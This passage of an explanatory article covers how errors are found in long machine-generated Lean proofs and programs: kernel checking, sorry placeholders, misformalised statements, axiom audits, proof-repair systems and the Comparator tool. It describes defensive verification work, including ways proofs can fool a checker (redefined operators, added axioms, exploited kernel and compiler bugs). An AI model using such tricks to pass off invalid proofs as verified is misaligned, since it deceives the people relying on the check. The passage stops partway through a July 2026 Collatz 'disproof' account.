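# Finding the error in long machine-generated proofs and programs

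## What does it mean to locate an error in a long proof or program?

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from accepted assumptions, called axioms, and results already proved to a new statement. A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out in order. If one step of a proof does not follow from what comes before it, the proof does not establish its conclusion. Similarly, one wrong instruction can make everything a program computes afterwards wrong. Proofs and programs used to be only as long as people had the patience to make them, but language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, have removed that limit. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 has 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person can read that much, so someone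 who suspects an error needs another way to look for it.

### Formal and informal proofs

Most mathematicians write informal proofs, in ordinary prose with formulas, and leave out what a trained reader can supply. The reader must judge whether each step follows, and both writers and readers make mistakes. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. Three were removed the next day, leaving 719. The Indian Express reported that month that one of the three contained a sign error, which invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two depended on.

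A formal proof is written in a language with exact rules, so that a program can check every step. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. Examples include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, but most large AI-generated formal proofs are now in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as both a programming language and a proof assistant, and says he uses it mainly for Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

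Authors write fairly terse text in Lean. A large part of the system, the elaborator, fills in the missing detail and translates the text into a much simpler core language. A small part, the kernel, then checks that the translation obeys the rules of Lean's logic. According to *Elaboration and Compilation* in the official Lean Language Reference, the simple core language allows the kernel to stay small, and the kernel's check guards against bugs in the elaborator. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?* quotes Adam Chlipala's definition, which says that a reader can ignore any bugs in the search for a proof and rely only on the small program that checks the result. The check is therefore the same whether a professor or a language model found the proof. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own independent checkers, which read the same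 proof from an exported file.

Proofs and programs are both fragile, but they are also formally related. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a mathematical statement corresponds to a type, the label that tells a programming language what kind of value to expect, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program that produces a value of that type. Checking a proof then amounts to checking that a program has its declared type.

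Proofs and programs also need a specification, the exact statement of what a theorem claims or what a program must do. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data-compression library, into Lean. The converted code passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. This proof is a much stronger result than passing the tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tried, but "correct" here means only that the code meets its specification.

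A formal and an informal proof of the same theorem may use different arguments. OpenAI published a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper together with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. But because the two differ, checking one reveals little about whether the other is correct, so anyone looking for an error first has to decide which to check.

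### A proof as a graph of steps

The logical structure of a proof is a graph, even though the proof is written as a sequence. Each step is a node, and an arrow runs to it from every earlier step it uses. Mathematicians who formalise a large theorem often draw this graph in advance. For the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, they had a map, called a blueprint, of the statements and how they depend on one another. Volunteers could pick a single statement and prove it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

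The graph determines how much damage an error does, because a bad step undermines only the steps that depend on it, directly or through other steps. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude proved 30,300 intermediate theorems on the way and used 29,500 of them. A flaw in any theorem it used could have invalidated the whole proof, but a flaw in one of the roughly 800 others would not have affected it.

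### Detection, localisation and repair

A well-known false derivation shows how an error differs from its symptoms.

1. a = b, where b is not zero (assumption)
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) (factor both sides)
5. a + b = b (divide both sides by a − b)
6. 2b = b (replace a by b, using line 1)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by b)

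Line 7 is obviously wrong, but noticing this is only detection, which doesn't show where the error is. Localisation means identifying line 5, which divides by the factor a − b. Since a equals b, that factor is zero, and arithmetic does not allow division by zero. Lines 6 and 7 are as false as line 5, but they follow from it correctly, so a reader who checks each line only against the lines it uses will object only to line 5. Line 5 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that does not follow from what precedes it.

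Repairing an error is also a separate task from locating it. The division would be valid if a and b differed, but that contradicts line 1, so this argument cannot be repaired. When the theorem is true, the repair might take a minute or several years, and we can't tell which from the error's location.

Not every error produces an absurd conclusion. Someone who cancels the two sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid rule, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would miss the error.

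Programs behave in much the same way. Here is a short one in the language Python:

```
1  names = ["Cho", "Adams", "Brandt"]
2  names = names.sort()
3  title = "Guest list"
4  print(title)
5  print(names[0])
```

The instruction `names.sort()` sorts the existing list in place and returns `None`, Python's empty value. Line 2 therefore overwrites the list with `None`. Lines 3 and 4 run normally. The program crashes when line 5 tries to read the first name from `None`, and the error message points to line 5. The fault is three lines earlier; in a large program, millions of executed instructions may separate the fault from the crash. Deleting `names =` from line 2 fixes the error. A programmer who trusts the error message may instead change line 5 to skip an empty value, which stops the crash but leaves the guest list lost.

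### Four places where an error can sit

In the cases so far, the error has been in a step. It can also be in the statement the proof establishes, in something the specification leaves out, or in the checker.

Division by zero is only one kind of faulty step. A step can also be valid in every case except one. An old joke proof that all horses have the same colour starts with a single horse, which has one colour, and then goes from any number N to N + 1. Leaving out one horse gives a group of N that share a colour, and leaving out a different horse gives another such group. The two groups overlap, so all N + 1 horses match. This works for every N from 2 upwards but fails for N = 1, where the two groups have no horse in common. A step can also be missing. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof that does not exist yet. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean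 Proof*, the editor still shows marks of success for a theorem that relies on such a gap elsewhere, and the user has to ask Lean for a list of the theorem's axioms to discover it.

When the error is in the statement, every step of a proof may be valid while the proof establishes something other than what its reader believes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, contains a Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the definition, because a false statement can be well-formed. A formal statement that does not mean what its author or reader thinks it means is called a misformalisation. This one would soon be noticed, since it has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a statement weaker, and so easier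 to prove, would not be exposed in this way. The code can also differ openly from the paper's claim. The post estimates that, of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

An omission from the specification is harder to locate, because no line is wrong. Suppose the specification of a compression program requires only that decompression return the original file. A program that copies every file unchanged provably meets this requirement for all inputs, even though it compresses nothing. The specification also doesn't limit running time or memory, so a program that takes a century per file would satisfy it too.

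Finally, the checker is itself a program and can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records a bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False. In Lean, False has no correct proof and every other statement follows from it, so a checker that accepts it will accept anything. Bugs outside the kernel can also let invalid proofs through. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how Lean's logical definition of one text operation returned an empty text where the compiled version returned the whole text. The firm used that contradiction to derive a very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem, although the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers have since fixed both bugs.

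Reading the steps closely exposes only errors in the steps. A misstatement, an omission or a bug in the checker lies outside the chain of reasoning, so the reader has to look for it separately.

### One bad step in 2²⁰

Length is the main obstacle to locating errors in steps. Suppose a proof has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, exactly one of which is bad, and assume for now that checking any step settles whether it follows from the steps it uses. One bad step in a million is realistic. If a prover has an independent one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, a proof of this length has about a 65% chance of containing at least one error.

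Reading the whole proof takes 2²⁰ checks and is certain to find the error. A reader who starts at the beginning and stops at the bad step needs about half as many on average, but a proof without errors requires all of them. At one minute per step, the full check takes roughly 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work.

Checking a random sample of steps saves almost no work for a reader who wants a good chance of finding the error. If one of the proof's 2²⁰ steps is bad, a random sample of k different steps has a k/2²⁰ chance of including it. For 1,000 steps that is about 0.1%. A 95% chance requires 996,148 steps, or 95% of the proof. A clean sample is also weak evidence that the proof is correct. Someone who gave even odds that the proof had one bad step, and then found no error in 1,000 random steps, should lower that probability only to about 49.98%.

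Sampling works much better when errors are common. If 1% of the steps were bad, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. So sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how common errors are in a proof, but a very poor way to rule out a single flaw.

The assumption of perfect checks also matters. Suppose a reader wrongly objects to one sound step in a thousand, which would be a good record for a person. Over the whole proof, the reader would raise about 1,050 false alarms, and the one real error, if the reader notices it, would be among them.

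### How to compare methods

Better methods exist, but they divide the work differently, so comparing them requires more than one measure. The prover is the party that claims a result, and the verifier is the usually much weaker party that must decide whether to accept it.

The verifier's work is the number of steps it checks or the computing it needs. Even a fully automatic check can take a lot of computing. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines of Claude's Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The prover's work is whatever a method requires beyond finding the argument. This too can be large. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, estimates that formalising that proof took about 20 work-years, according to The Indian Express.

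Some methods let the verifier ask the prover questions. Each question and its answer make up one round, and the prover must remain available until the last round. Methods also rely on assumptions, for instance that the verifier judges single steps correctly, or that any errors are honest mistakes. The second assumption is doubtful for AI-generated work. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The remaining measure is whether a method identifies the bad step or only establishes that one exists.

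On the example of 2²⁰ steps, the two simple methods compare as follows.

| Measure | Reading every step | Reading 1,000 random steps |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's work | 1,048,576 checks | 1,000 checks |
| Prover's extra work | None | None |
| Rounds of questions | None | None |
| Assumptions | Every check is right | Every check is right, and the choice of steps is truly random |
| Chance of finding the error | 100% | About 0.1% |
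| Names the bad step | Yes | Yes, if the sample contains it |

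## How does a proof checker find the step that fails?

A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so checking a million steps need not take nine years. Here is a complete Lean proof that n + 4 ≤ 3n for every natural number n ≥ 2.

```
1  theorem bound (n : Nat) (h : 2 ≤ n) : n + 4 ≤ 3 * n := by
2    have step1 : n + 4 ≤ 2 * n + 2 := by omega
3    have step2 : 2 * n + 2 ≤ 3 * n := by omega
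4    exact Nat.le_trans step1 step2
```

Line 1 states the theorem, and the other lines prove it through an intermediate quantity, 2n + 2. `have` introduces an intermediate claim. `omega` is a tactic, which is a command that tries to build a proof automatically, and it handles sums and inequalities of whole numbers. Line 4 combines the two claims with a library theorem, `Nat.le_trans`, which derives x ≤ z from x ≤ y and y ≤ z.

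### From source text to kernel

The elaborator comes first. In this example, it infers that every number is a natural number, and it runs the tactics. When `omega` succeeds, it produces a piece of proof in Lean's core language, usually much longer than the tactic call. The elaborator combines these pieces into one large expression, the proof term, and passes it to the kernel.

Wherever the term applies a theorem, the kernel checks that the inputs have the form the theorem requires. It does not search for a proof. At line 4 it looks up what `step1` establishes, n + 4 ≤ 2n + 2, so x must be n + 4 and y must be 2n + 2. After checking that `step2` also starts from 2n + 2, it derives n + 4 ≤ 3n and compares this with line 1. The procedure is the same whatever the theorem is about, so a program can carry it out on proofs that no person understands.

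A short step can still take a long time to check. The kernel treats two expressions as equal if they compute to the same result, so the claim that a program returns 0 on a certain input can have a one-word proof, `rfl`. To check that proof, the kernel in effect runs the program. If the program takes a billion operations, the check may take about as many.

Tactics take additional time because they search for a proof. CoqHammer, a tool that sends goals from the proof assistant Coq to external automatic provers, by default allows 20 seconds for the search and 5 more to rebuild the result inside Coq (Kasibatla, Agrawal et al., *Cobblestone*, 2026).

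### A proof with one false claim

Suppose the author picks 2n + 4 as the intermediate quantity instead of 2n + 2:

```
2    have step1 : n + 4 ≤ 2 * n + 4 := by omega
3    have step2 : 2 * n + 4 ≤ 3 * n := by omega
```

Line 2 is still true, and Lean accepts it. Line 3 is false, because for n = 2 it claims that 8 ≤ 6. Lean marks the word `omega` on line 3 and prints a message roughly like this one (the wording varies between versions):

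```
omega could not prove the goal:
a possible counterexample may satisfy the constraints
  2 ≤ a ≤ 3
where
 a := ↑n
```

The letter a stands for n, so the values to try are 2 and 3. The message comes from the elaborator, as do almost all the errors an author sees. `omega` built no proof of line 3, so the kernel has nothing to check there. If the kernel rejected a proof term, Lean could report only which theorem failed, because proof terms have no line numbers.

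To learn whether anything else is wrong, the author can put `sorry` in place of the failed part:

```
3    have step2 : 2 * n + 4 ≤ 3 * n := sorry
```

Lean now accepts `step2` without proof and goes on to line 4, which passes. So the rest of the proof is correct if `step2` holds. The theorem is still unproved, and Lean warns that it uses `sorry`. Lean puts the warning on the theorem's name on line 1, even though the gap is on line 3.

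The placeholder also helps find what is missing from a proof. The system in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lets a language model write `sorry` wherever it has no proof yet, then deletes the word before compiling. Lean then gives an error showing exactly what remains to be proved there.

A checker catches a missing condition by leaving it as an open goal. A formalisation of the false derivation of 2 = 1 would get stuck at line 5, which divides by a − b. Lean's cancellation theorem requires a proof that the cancelled factor is not zero, and no such proof exists because a = b.

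### Why the reported position can mislead

In the four-line proof, the reported position is almost right, but the repair also changes line 2, where Lean reported no error. The claim on line 2 was true but led to a quantity that was too large.

In longer proofs, the mistake can be much further from the step that fails. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that writes and repairs Lean proofs. One of its test theorems says that every number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3. The system tried induction, which proves a claim for n by assuming it for smaller numbers, but it set up this assumption in a form that the later steps could not use. Those steps failed, but the mistake was in the line that began the induction, and nothing inserted at the point of failure would have helped. The system rewrote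 the proof around a stronger statement, about all numbers up to a bound, and after that only one small step needed repair.

Types can also make Lean report an error far from its cause. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose a theorem declares a and b as natural numbers on its first line, and a step forty lines later claims that a − b + b = a. Most readers would accept the step because it is true for integers, but for natural numbers it fails at a = 3 and b = 5, where the left side is 5. Lean reports the step, but the cause may be the word `Nat` forty lines earlier. Lean's elaborator can also assign the type itself. If nothing in the context indicates otherwise, it treats 1/2 as a division of natural numbers, which gives 0. MechMath's instructions to its language model warn about both problems.

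One mistake can also produce many messages. If the author misspells `step1` as `stpe1` on line 2, Lean accepts that line and then reports `step1` as unknown on line 4. Fifty later uses of the name could produce fifty errors. According to Qiu and colleagues, a long proof can produce hundreds of messages in one run, and a single flaw can cause many of them in otherwise correct code. The repair instructions in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) therefore give priority to an early syntax error or an early use of a name where it is not defined. They also mention that line numbers can cause minor confusion, because Lean counts from the top of the whole file, whereas the language model receives the failed part separately.

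Even the error message and the full list of current assumptions may not reveal what the author meant to do. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) includes proofs that fail because they use the wrong library theorem. The model that explains these failures also receives the name of the intended theorem, which a person debugging a real proof wouldn't have.

### An unproved step may still be true

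The possible counterexample in the message about line 3 was a real one. But `omega` also fails and prints a possible counterexample for n ≤ n × n, which is true for every natural number. The tactic handles only linear arithmetic, so it treats n × n as an unknown number unrelated to n. A tactic's failure therefore shows only that it did not find a proof.

The simplest way to settle such a case is to try values. Putting n = 2 into `step2` gives 8 ≤ 6, and the matter is closed. An author who wants the same certainty as for a theorem can have Lean check the negation:

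```
theorem step2_false : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, 2 ≤ n → 2 * n + 4 ≤ 3 * n := by
  intro claim
  have bad := claim 2 (by omega)
  omega
```

The proof assumes the claim, applies it to 2, and derives a contradiction. The kernel checks this like any other proof, so `step2` is false unless Lean itself has an error.

The system in *BlueprintRepair* (2026) labels two kinds of failure differently because they need different repairs. If the kernel has accepted a refutation of a statement, the language model should drop or replace the statement. If the prover ran out of its budget, the model should split the statement into smaller ones or write the proof itself.

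Qiu and colleagues give an example from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. To prove that x(π − x)/π ≤ sin x, MechMath tried to use 2y/π as an intermediate bound, which required y(π − y)/π ≤ 2y/π for all y between 0 and π/2. Lean could report only that this step had no proof. A language model in the system then tried y = 0.5, where the left side is about 0.42 and the right side is about 0.32. As in the four-line proof above, the theorem was true but the intermediate inequality was false. MechMath stopped working on the step and returned to the overall argument.

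Counterexamples can also expose a faulty theorem. Among 40 number theory problems from the ProverBench benchmark, the system found four that were wrong as stated. One was the claim that no product of six consecutive natural numbers is a fifth power. It can't be proved because it allows the numbers to start at 0, and 0 × 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 is 0⁵.

If trial values reveal no counterexample to a step, the step may still be false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it equals 41 × 41, which is not prime.

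### Isolating failures automatically

Isolating the failing step suits proofs by language models well, because many failed proofs have a reasonable plan. *MathAdv* (2026) finds that they often break on a missing step, an unsuitable tactic or a library theorem that doesn't exist, so throwing away the whole proof wastes a lot of good work. Qiu and colleagues note that if the proof is sent back to the model with all the error messages, the text grows with each round and the model attends less well to the remaining errors.

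MechMath instead uses a component called the Sorrifier, which works in a loop:

1. Compile the proof. If the only remaining complaints are about `sorry`, stop.
2. Select one error and find the smallest block of the proof that contains it.
3. If that block is a `have`, keep its claim and replace its proof with `sorry`. If it is a chain of calculations, replace the whole chain. If the error lies outside any block, cut the text off at the error and put `sorry` there.
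4. Return to step 1.

It makes only one change per round because errors cascade. Once the real fault is gone, the messages that depended on it disappear at the next compilation, and the correct code that had triggered them survives. The loop gives up if compilation times out, if a change leaves the text as it was, or if it reaches a fixed number of rounds. Over 104 successful uses on one benchmark, it kept 74.5% of the lines on average. Individual cases on this and a second benchmark ranged from 5% to 98%.

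The idea comes from APOLLO, an earlier system for Lean (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025). APOLLO first corrects common syntax mistakes by fixed rules, then parses the proof into nested blocks. Using Lean's list of errors and their positions, it deletes bad lines and malformed blocks, and inserts `sorry` where a block makes sense but leaves something unproved. Deletion alone is sometimes enough, as in one school-level problem where the model had added superfluous commands to an otherwise correct sub-proof.

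Coq requires a different approach because an ordinary run stops at the first error. Cobblestone, a system by Kasibatla and colleagues, uses the bullets that separate the parts of a Coq proof. It runs the commands before the first bullet. If one fails, Cobblestone replaces it and everything below it with `admit`, Coq's version of `sorry`, and marks the part as unfinished. If they all succeed, it marks them as correct and repeats the process for each bulleted part, including nested ones. It thus records the pieces that already work, even those that come after a failure.

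When a command splits the goal into cases and the next command fails, Cobblestone keeps the split and puts an `admit` in each case. If a proof is one long sequence of commands with no separate parts, Cobblestone finds only the first failure. In one of its evaluations, only 43% of the model-written proofs had any bullets to mark separate parts.

All three systems then try to fill the holes. APOLLO runs Lean's built-in solvers on each one. It turns the holes that remain into separate small theorems, sends them back to the language model, and repeats the procedure. In one worked example, the solvers closed four of the six holes left by the first attempt, and a second round closed the other two. Cobblestone uses CoqHammer in the same role. MechMath has a language model write each hole as a self-contained theorem with only the assumptions it needs. A second check then looks for missing assumptions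 and counterexamples before the system works on the theorem further. This check found a logical error in 1% to 7% of the extracted theorems, depending on the benchmark.

The check matters because a hole can have three different causes, which Qiu and colleagues distinguish. The claim may be true and only its proof bad, which is the case where isolation works best. If the claim is false, isolation shows where the problem is, but the surrounding argument has to change. If the structure of the proof is wrong, as in the induction above, the position of the hole may be little help in finding the cause.

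### Results, and what isolation contributes

| System | Test | Solved | Average cost per problem | Language model without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO, with the model Goedel-Prover-SFT | 244 competition problems in Lean (miniF2F) | 65.6% | 362 proof samples | 64.7% with 25,600 samples |
| Cobblestone, with GPT-4 | 400 theorems from Coq projects | 43% | $1.25 and 14.7 minutes | 25% with 20 samples |
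| MechMath, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 Putnam problems from 2025, in Lean | 11 of 12 | $18.50 and 114 minutes (solved problems) | 0 of 12 with 32 attempts |

The rows are not comparable because the problems and the underlying models differ too much. MechMath also solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F problems, so the APOLLO row mainly reflects what models could do in 2025.

The gains also depend on the baseline. Ospanov and colleagues report that OpenAI's general-purpose model o3-mini rose from 3.3% to 40.2% with APOLLO, but the lower figure is for a single attempt. With 32 attempts and no APOLLO, o3-mini reached 24.6%. Goedel-V2, a much stronger specialised prover, reached 84.9% with 63 samples when using APOLLO and with 128 on its own.

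None of these numbers measures how much the isolation itself contributes, apart from the solvers and the extra attempts. The APOLLO experiments don't separate these effects, because their only baseline switches off all the repairs at once. For o4-mini, most of the gain came in the first round, and Ospanov and colleagues attribute it largely to the syntax corrections and the solvers.

There is better evidence on Cobblestone, which Kasibatla and colleagues tested with CoqHammer removed and the isolation kept. Success fell from 48% to 25% on one set of 100 theorems and from 38% to 16% on another. Sampling the same model 20 times gave 25% and 19%, so on these sets isolation without a strong solver did no better than no isolation at all. But the solver doesn't account for all of the full system's success either. Counting a theorem as solved when either plain sampling or a single run of CoqHammer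 proves it gives 37% and 31%, still clearly below the full system. Isolation seems to help mainly by cutting problems down to a size that a solver can handle.

Of the three, only MechMath has been directly tested with isolation removed, and the test was very small. Qiu and colleagues took four Putnam problems and allowed each strategy 128 calls to the language model. Starting afresh after every failure solved none of the problems, repeatedly repairing the whole proof solved three, and isolation with the Sorrifier solved all four. On the three problems that both repeated repair and isolation solved, repair cost about $74 in total and isolation about $33, but one problem accounts for nearly all of that difference. Four problems are too few to establish a success rate, but the results make it plausible that isolation saves money on long proofs, where repeated repair performs worst.

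A person, rather than a solver, can fill the holes. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MathEye, a system that isolates the failures in a Lean proof and then asks a mathematician questions in ordinary notation. Many holes depend on one another, so MathEye looks for the set of claims that would settle the rest with the least effort. In one proof about an odd function f, two holes concerned the value f(0) and an application of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Both served only to show that f(x) is the integral of its derivative from 0 to x, so MathEye asked one question about that formula instead of two separate questions. Across the tests, this selection cut the number of questions by 55%.

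MathEye completed 28 of 30 problems in analysis and algebra, while five fully automatic systems completed 9 between them. The comparison makes MathEye look better than it is, partly because it had human help. The mathematician's "yes" can also enter the proof as an assumption, which the kernel accepts without proof. If the answer is wrong, Lean will still accept everything built on it.

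## What errors can remain in a proof that the checker accepts?

The kernel checks only that a proof term establishes a formal statement, given certain axioms. In an accepted proof, the statement may still differ from what its readers think it means, even if a mathematician has approved it. An axiom may also be false, or the kernel itself may have a bug.

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, demonstrates several such flaws with seven tiny Lean files. All seven build successfully, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one treats 1 as a prime number. The remaining file has no such flaw. Three of the flawed files tamper with a definition or a type, and they pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel. Two others rely on a placeholder or an extra axiom, which appears when the user has Lean list the theorem's axioms. The last flawed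 file skips the kernel during the build, so it fails when a kernel checks the proof again. Sonny designed these files as demonstrations, so they don't show how often each flaw occurs in practice.

### Statements that mean something else

Changing a definition takes very little effort. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives essentially this example:

```
1  local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
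2  theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

Line 1 makes the plus sign mean multiplication in the rest of the file. Line 2 therefore means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, and Lean proves it by calculation. But Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. According to Rute, the file passed the normal build, a second run of the kernel and a check of the axioms. The kernel correctly checked the statement it received, so this is not a kernel bug.

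Nobody would write line 1 by accident, but honest authors make mistakes with the same effect. Suppose an author wants a theorem about pairs of numbers where a − b is negative:

```
theorem far (a b : Nat) (h : a - b < 0) : a + 100 = b := by omega
```

The conclusion is absurd, since for a = 1 and b = 2 it becomes 101 = 2. Lean accepts the theorem because its subtraction of natural numbers never gives a result below 0, so no pair of numbers satisfies `h`. Logicians call a theorem that applies to nothing vacuous. Every conclusion follows from a contradictory assumption, so the author could have written almost any conclusion here.

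A simple test exposes this mistake. The author keeps the assumptions and replaces the conclusion with False:

```
example (a b : Nat) (h : a - b < 0) : False := by omega
```

If Lean accepts this, the assumptions contradict one another. If `omega` fails, they may still do so. A proof that particular values satisfy all the assumptions is more convincing. With the corrected assumption a < b, the values a = 1 and b = 2 satisfy them all, and also show that the theorem is false. Definitions can be tested in a similar way. An author who defines "prime" can try to prove in Lean that 7 is prime and that 1 is not.

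A condition can also be missing from the theorem's conclusion, which makes the statement weaker than it should be and may make it suspiciously easy to prove. This happened with problem 124 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal statement of the problem in Lean within hours. The problem concerns sets of bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power at most once.

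In the version that Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of every base, which makes the answer easy to derive:

1. Take any power x greater than 1. For each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series.
2. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.
3. So no power exceeds the total of the smaller powers by more than 1. A known result, Brown's criterion, then implies that every whole number is a sum of the required kind.

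Erdős and his co-authors had asked a harder question in 1996, in which the powers of each base start later and 1 is not available. The totals in step 1 are then too small for the argument to work. That version was still open when Aristotle's proof appeared. The Lean statement accurately translated the problem as the website gave it, but the website had already left out the restriction. Finding the error therefore required checking the older paper, since comparing the code with the website's text would not have revealed it.

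Counts of faulty statements tend to miss this kind of error. MechMath found that four of 40 ProverBench problems (10%) were wrong, but it detected them because they were false. A statement that is true but too weak has no counterexample, and a system that proves it records a success. The real rate of misformalisation in a benchmark may therefore be higher than the rate of false statements. The sample of 40 is also too small to say much about benchmarks in general.

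### Assumptions that nobody has proved

Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, including a false one:

```
1  axiom shortcut : ∀ n : Nat, n * n = n
2  theorem strange : 2 = 4 := (shortcut 2).symm
3  #print axioms strange
```

Line 1 assumes that every natural number equals its own square. Line 2 applies this to 2 and gets 2 = 4. The kernel accepts the theorem, because it does follow from the axiom. The command on line 3 is an axiom audit. Lean goes through everything that the proof uses, directly or through other theorems, and prints the axioms it finds:

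```
'strange' depends on axioms: [shortcut]
```

The audit also finds a `sorry` in a distant file, listed as `sorryAx`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. An extra axiom is not always a mistake, since mathematicians often assume an unproved conjecture in a proof, but the proof then establishes the theorem only if the conjecture is true.

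A less obvious assumption is that compiled code gives the right answer. When a calculation would take the kernel too long, Lean can compile it into machine code, run it and accept the answer through an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on every function whose compiled version differs from its logical definition. Trail of Bits exploited one such difference in its fake proof of Fermat's theorem. The firm found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, on code review. The bug was present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

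An axiom audit can miss errors. Rute's theorem passes because it uses no unusual axioms, and a proof that exploits a kernel bug may not need any axioms at all. The list of axioms also comes from the same running copy of Lean that processed the file, so it is only as trustworthy as that copy.

### Checking an exported proof against a separate statement

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Lean can't simply forbid them, because tactics are programs of this kind. But a malicious program can interfere with the kernel if both run in the same process. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a kernel bug that allowed one such attack. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that the bug created no new danger, because a malicious program running in the kernel's process already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

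The remedy is to export the proof and check it elsewhere. The exported file contains definitions, statements and proof terms as plain data. A separate checker verifies every item in order without running the author's programs. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a single command for this, `lake check`, which exports the project and checks it again in a sandbox that limits what a program can access. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command.

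Rechecking alone does not establish that the author proved the right theorem. For that purpose the Lean developers offer Comparator, which Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, classes as a "challenge-solution verifier". Someone other than the prover writes the challenge, a short file with the required statement and `sorry` in place of its proof. The prover submits a solution with a theorem of the same name. Comparator then works roughly as follows:

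1. It builds both files in isolation and exports them.
2. It compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on.
3. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that the challenge does not permit.
4. It passes the exported proof to the kernel, and to other checkers if the user wants.

Rute's trick fails at step 2. The plus sign refers to ordinary addition in the challenge but to `instNatAdd` in the solution, and the exported file shows this difference, which the on-screen display hides. SafeVerify, an older tool, also compares a submission with a specification. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it guards against extra axioms, faulty tactics and programs that tamper with Lean's records.

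Comparator reduces what a person has to read from a proof that may have millions of lines to a challenge that may fit on a page. Someone still has to read the challenge carefully. If it contains the assumption a − b < 0, the solution will contain it too, and Comparator will find that they match.

### The Collatz "disproof" of July 2026

The procedures so far assume that the kernel works. That assumption failed in July 2026 for an apparent solution to a famous problem.

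The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. An alleged proof that circulated among Lean users in 2025 raised suspicion because it was so short. In the discussion that Sweeney (2025) started in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, Michael Rothgang thought that 140 lines could not possibly be enough. This reaction is sensible, but it depends on a reader's sense of how hard the problem is and doesn't identify a wrong step.

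On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. A disproof doesn't have to name a starting number that fails, so a reader can't always test its conclusion by calculation. Acceptance by two separate checkers would normally be strong evidence.

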